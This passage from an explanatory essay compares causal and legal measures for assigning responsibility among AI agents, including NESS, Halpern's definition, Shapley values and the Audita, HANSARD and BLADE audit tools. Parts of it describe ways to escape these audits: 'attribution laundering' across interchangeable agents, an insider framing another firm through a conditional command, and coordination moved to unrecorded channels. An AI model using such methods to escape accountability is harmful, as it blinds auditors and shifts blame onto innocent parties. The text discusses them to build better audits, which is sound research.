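The short rule "C and (A or B)" describes the fourth version, in which the medicines spoil if C's agent acts and finds at least one wrong note.

An auditor who applies the but-for test removes one item at a time and finds only one cause, C's agent. But removing both notes together would also have saved the medicines.

Under the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in a 1985 article, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. A's note and C's agent are together sufficient to spoil the medicines. Without A's note, C's agent is not sufficient, so A's note is a cause. B's note is a cause for the same reason. The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts leads to the same result, because it treats each of two acts as a cause if either alone would have done the damage.

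Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation describes an event as a set of variables linked by rules like the one above. In the version Halpern published in 2015, an auditor changes the suspected cause and may hold other facts as they actually were. The suspect is a cause if the change prevents the harm and no smaller part of the change would have been enough. Removing A's note alone doesn't prevent the harm, whatever the auditor holds fixed, but removing both notes does. The two notes are therefore a joint cause, and C's agent is a second cause by itself.

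Holding facts fixed is useful when one cause acts before another that would have done the same harm. Suppose C's agent had opened A's note first, changed the temperature and never looked at B's. Under the but-for test, A's note would not be a cause, because without it the agent would have gone on to B's note and the medicines would still have been ruined. Under Halpern's definition, the auditor holds fixed the fact that the agent never opened B's note, removes A's, and finds that the medicines survive. A's note is therefore a cause and B's is not. The auditor can do this only if the log records which notes the agent opened.

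*AUDITA* proves that the NESS test and Halpern's definition identify the same causes when an extra mistake can never prevent the harm. Shared memory doesn't always meet that condition. If A's agent had written 20°C and B's agent had written 25°C, C's agent might have noticed the conflict and checked the label.

### Degrees and shares

These tests show whether something was a cause, but not how much of one. In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the suspected cause became decisive. A's note becomes decisive once B's is gone, so k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2, as is B's. C's agent was already decisive, so k is 0 and its degree is 1. The degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the damages.

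If ten firms had written the same wrong note, nine of the notes would have to be removed before the tenth became decisive. Each firm's degree of responsibility would be 1/10, even though it was no less careless.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected given what they believed beforehand. Suppose only A wrote a wrong note, and A believed there was a 90% chance that C's agent would check the label. A's degree of responsibility would be 0 if the agent checked and 1 if it didn't, so A's degree of blame is 0.1. This is closer to the legal idea of foreseeability, but a court would also ask whether A had good reason to expect the check.

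Shapley values, which come from game theory, do add up to the whole. An auditor removes A's note, B's note and C's agent in each of the six possible orders and gives the credit to whichever removal first averts the harm. In the four orders where C's agent is removed first or second, its removal saves the medicines. In the other two, C's agent is removed last, and the credit goes to whichever note is removed second, which is A's in one order and B's in the other. The shares are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C.

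| Measure | A's note | B's note | C's agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| But-for cause | No | No | Yes |
| NESS cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern's definition | Part of a joint cause | Part of a joint cause | A cause alone |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Shapley share of $120,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

The same method can also be used when outcomes depend on chance. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. They would therefore still have had a 12% chance of crashing (20% of 60%) if both had braked.

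The first car's decision not to brake raises the chance of a crash by 48 percentage points if the other car brakes (from 12% to 60%) and by 80 points if it doesn't (from 20% to 100%). The average is 64 points, so the first car's degree of responsibility is 0.64. The second car's figures are 8 and 40 points, which gives 0.24. The two degrees add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there is a 12% chance of a crash even if both cars brake.

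The first car gets more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. A court might do the opposite and ask why anyone had sent out a car that could hardly stop in snow. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

### What the synergy residual adds

Sardianos and colleagues worry that somebody could deliberately spread a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that none of them is a but-for cause. They call this attribution laundering, and HANSARD includes a measure to detect it, the synergy residual. To calculate it, an auditor takes the harm that would disappear if all the agents were removed together, subtracts the harm that would disappear if each were removed alone, and divides the result by the first figure.

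Removing both writers' notes averts all of the harm, while removing either note alone averts none. The residual is therefore (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. A court can infer from this that the notes were decisive in combination, though neither was decisive alone, and D can use that finding to respond when A and B blame each other.

If the auditor includes C's agent, the residual becomes (1 − 0 − 0 − 1)/1 = 0. The two notes still duplicate each other, but the residual no longer shows it because the decisive role of C's agent cancels it out. An auditor should therefore calculate a separate residual for the writers and state who was in the group. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the measure behaves when some agents duplicate one another and others are individually decisive, as in the fourth version. They also warn that ordinary backup systems look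 like laundering, because engineers deliberately duplicate agents so that one can take over from another.

HANSARD reports Shapley shares and the residual, but not the degree of responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues argue that the degree doesn't fit Halpern's newer definition, because the degree counts changes to other facts, which that definition doesn't allow. They instead report how many agents the auditor had to hold fixed. Audita keeps the degree. It adds the number of items in the joint cause to the number of items held fixed, then divides 1 by the total. For the two notes, this again gives 1/2.

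### Why a share is not a verdict

None of these measures depends on whether anybody was careless. If B's agent had copied 20°C from an official sheet with an undetectable misprint, B's Shapley share would still be $20,000, but B would owe nothing in negligence.

The shares also depend on whom the auditor includes. M's search returned the notes, so the medicines would also have been safe without M. If the auditor includes M, A and B each owe $10,000, and C and M each owe $50,000. The harm also required D to put its medicines in C's cold store. If the auditor includes D as well, A's and B's shares fall to $6,000 each, and C, M and D each bear $36,000. The arithmetic is correct, but D, an innocent victim, would bear 30% of its own loss.

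Another weakness of Shapley values as evidence about a single accident is that they average over situations that never happened. *FunnelAudit* (2026) compared them with a direct measure of responsibility in recommender systems, software that chooses which products to show. Where the software had included an item, the part with the highest Shapley score was responsible in at least 96% of incidents. But the scores could not prove responsibility for a particular incident, because some of the combinations they average over would have produced a different result.

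C may owe D the whole $120,000 as a bailee before anyone calculates a share. If C then seeks a contribution from A and B, an English court will decide what is just and equitable, considering how blameworthy each firm was and how much it contributed to the damage. A judge could start from the Shapley shares and depart from them substantially if A had ignored three warnings.

### How Audita reaches a finding

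Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen of Duke University designed Audita to combine these causal measures with rules of conduct. Every agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. In the medicines case, C's agent would cite both notes and state that it was setting the cold store to 20°C.

After an accident, Audita traces the citations backwards from the harm. It drops any message whose intended effect never reached the outcome, such as a command that a safety lock blocked. It then calculates degrees of responsibility for the rest and reruns the events without each suspected cause. It reports a cause only if removing it reduces the risk of harm by at least a set amount.

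In its last step, Audita compares each participant's conduct with a list of duties registered in advance. It reports separately whether the participant had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach affected the outcome, and what the harm was. It can report that a participant broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or that it was involved but followed every rule. It also marks agents whose only role was to accurately pass on someone else's message.

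When an agent cites an earlier message, Audita treats the citation as an admission that the earlier message led to the new one. HANSARD doesn't accept an agent's own explanation as proof, which seems safer for shared memory. C's agent could cite both notes but have relied on only one, or it could leave out the note that mattered. Audita's reruns would catch many false citations, but they can't test a message that the agent never cited.

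### Audita's test results

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a group of agents solving school maths problems. One agent planned the work, three solved the problem, another combined their answers and the last checked the result. They introduced faults into some runs and measured the gap between each method's estimate of the degrees of responsibility and the correct degrees. A gap of zero is a perfect score.

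Audita had an average error of 0.159 in the version that works without knowing the correct answers, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley values did better than Audita, by 0.041 to 0.111.

These results need care because the "correct" degrees came from the same formula that Audita uses, with the same kind of duties. Without its duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408. In 138 of 145 harmful incidents, the researchers counted both the agent that made the mistake and the agent that combined the answers as causes, because they had given the combining agent a duty that should have stopped the error. A judge that names only one culprit cannot get a perfect score in these cases, however well it reasons. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, and today's models might do better.

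The researchers also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility run by robots, based on patterns in 42 public records of robot accidents. In one pattern, as in the fourth version, either of two commands is enough to cause the harm, and Audita gave each command 1/2 of the responsibility. Its error was zero for every pattern. This shows that, in a fully controlled world, Audita correctly calculates responsibility by its own definition, but it doesn't show whether that definition is fair.

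In 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita assigned no blame, but language-model judges selected a culprit every time, even though the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. This is a concern for any firm whose insurer uses a chatbot to determine fault from the logs.

The judges also had trouble with failures to act. In 74 incidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because someone had failed to order a halt. The judges blamed an innocent participant in 67% to 100% of runs unless the researchers' list of suspects included the one who had stayed silent. In the medicines case, M could similarly escape notice because its contribution was failing to run a check.

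Du and Chen also tested whether an insider could frame another party. Suppose B programs its agent to send a harmful command only if A's harmless note is present. A's note then becomes a real but-for cause of the harm. In 600 simulated incidents, the framed party had a causal degree of 1, but Audita never found it culpable because it had followed its duties. A measure based only on causation would have assigned responsibility to the framed party.

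### Who chooses the duties?

When Du and Chen then kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Audita's calculations can therefore be exact while its conclusion depends mostly on which standard somebody chose beforehand.

If A's registered duty is to copy figures accurately, A has met it, because the supplier's sheet listed 20°C for the tablets. If its duty is to link every medical instruction to a source and name the form of the drug, A is in breach. As memory operator, M might well write these rules, and it would have good reason to give A and B detailed duties and itself very few. A court isn't bound by the registered duties. It could find that A followed all of its own and still failed to take reasonable care, or that M should have had a duty that nobody registered.

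Audita also assigns no culpability for an honest error, one an agent makes while following all its duties. Du and Chen prove that this gap is unavoidable, because no standard based only on the record can both clear everybody who followed the rules and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. To do both, the auditor would have to know the right answer, which would mean solving the agent's task.

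An audit that clears parties who made honest errors fits negligence law reasonably well, but it fits product liability poorly because product liability doesn't depend on carelessness. A finding of "no breach" therefore doesn't settle a patient's claim over faulty software. Du and Chen say their output is material for courts and insurers and does not divide up legal liability.

### Finding the culprit from a log alone

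Most automated methods read the log of a failed task, without rerunning it, and identify the agent and step responsible. In 2025, the best methods on Who&When, the best-known test of this skill, identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. When Du and Chen repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B in 2026, the judges identified the right agent in 41% to 51% of cases and the right step in 26% to 34%. Audita had no advantage, at 41% for agents and 32% for steps, because it could not rerun the 184 recorded tasks.

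Newer methods look more closely at how agents use information. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a task in which a program correctly answered Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. A chart of who read what would show that the agent read the program's output, but not where the mistake began. BLADE therefore examines the most important handovers and estimates whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error.

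Guo and colleagues tested BLADE in October 2026 on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and its successor, Who&When Pro. It was the best or tied for best of eight methods on all five sets of runs. It named the correct step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a judge that read the whole log at once. Examining how agents used information contributed consistently to the gain, while tracing the links alone helped on only some sets. That examination would help D, because it separates a careless note by A from a misreading by C's agent.

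However, Who&When defines the decisive mistake as the earliest single mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. In the first version of the medicines case, that is A's note. Correcting C's failure to check the label would also have made the task succeed, and a court would consider that failure, but the benchmark would leave it out because it came later. In the fourth version, correcting only one of the two notes changes nothing, so the benchmark's correct answer is C's agent alone, without A or B. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent with a supervising or checking role stayed silent through the decisive mistake and was not labelled as responsible.

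Other benchmarks relax the scoring. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) includes a measure that counts an answer as correct if it comes within a few steps of the right one. That is sensible for an engineer looking for a fault, but it could point to the wrong company, since the next step in a log may belong to a different one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects several experts' views on each failure because more than one answer can be reasonable. This is closer to a trial, where each side calls its own expert.

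### When an auditor cannot rerun the events

Audita's reruns are exact only if the auditor has the same model, settings and tools and runs one test at a time, because running several at once can change rounding errors inside the model and produce a different answer. Most firms rent their models from a developer over the internet and control none of these conditions.

With a rented model, the auditor has to repeat the test many times and compare averages. Audita adds a margin for chance, which shrinks as the number of reruns grows. Suppose it requires a reduction in risk of at least 10 percentage points and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a false cause. With 100 reruns on each side, the margin is about 30 points, so the auditor must observe a reduction of about 40 points. With 1,000 reruns on each side, a reduction of about 19 points is enough.

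The invented test of C's agent described earlier, with its 93-point difference, would pass easily. A weaker influence might not, and A could then argue that the audit had found no cause. D should reply that failing to prove a cause is different from proving there was none. HANSARD makes this distinction explicit by reporting only that it found no cause within the limits of its search.

Reruns also miss any influence that wasn't recorded. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination to unrecorded channels, 15.7% of the responsibility was missing from Audita's results. In 1,200 simulated incidents, Audita never assigned the missing share to another party. That should reassure innocent firms, but it doesn't help D find the guilty one.

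Large groups are also a problem because the time needed roughly doubles with each additional suspect. Audita took about one second for eight suspects and 62 seconds for 14. If that rate continued, 40 suspects would take about 130 years. Around 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. An auditor would have to group the agents first, for example by company, and the choice of groups would affect the result.

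Shapley values also require a reliable score for each possible outcome. Bad advice is harder to recognise than spoiled medicine. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a language model sometimes gave different scores to the same answers when researchers repeated the test, even with settings meant to remove chance. The shares calculated from those scores changed too.

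### Do people agree with the formulas?

Early experiments gave some support to the formal approach. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes a game in which players counted triangles and then rated each player's responsibility for the group's result. A measure based on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicted the ratings better than either a simple but-for test or a measure of how far each player's count was from the right number.

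People also judge responsibility by how important someone's role looked beforehand. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, proposed a model that combines this with whether the person made a difference to the outcome. In the fourth version, A and B made equal differences, but most people would probably hold A more responsible if A were the official supplier of storage instructions and B an occasional contributor.

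Longer chains of decisions are harder to judge. *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (Saxena, Triantafyllou and Radanović, 2026) compared several formal measures with people's judgments in a large survey. The survey used a modified version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes over several rounds. No measure consistently matched people's judgments, which depended partly on how much information the players had when they decided. That influence is reasonable, because A should bear less blame for a danger it had no way to see. But the judgments also depended partly on biases about particular players, which is a good reason not to treat them as the correct answers.

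The formal measures also disagree with one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) used the card game Goofspiel to test Halpern's newer definition of causality and found that it often broke two rules the researchers thought a good definition should follow. Correcting for this changed the players' degrees of responsibility, with the largest total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the method. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic had already concluded in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) that no method is best in every respect, because the properties people want from a method conflict with one another. An expert who gives a court a single figure should therefore also explain which method produced it and how much the figure would change under another.

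Asking a language model to make the human judgment would not settle the matter. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues had ten models from three companies assign responsibility to partners in a joint task. People consider how hard each partner tried and how hard they could have tried, but the models' answers depended mostly on how much force each partner applied. The difference appeared mainly when the task failed, which is when a court or an insurer would want an answer.
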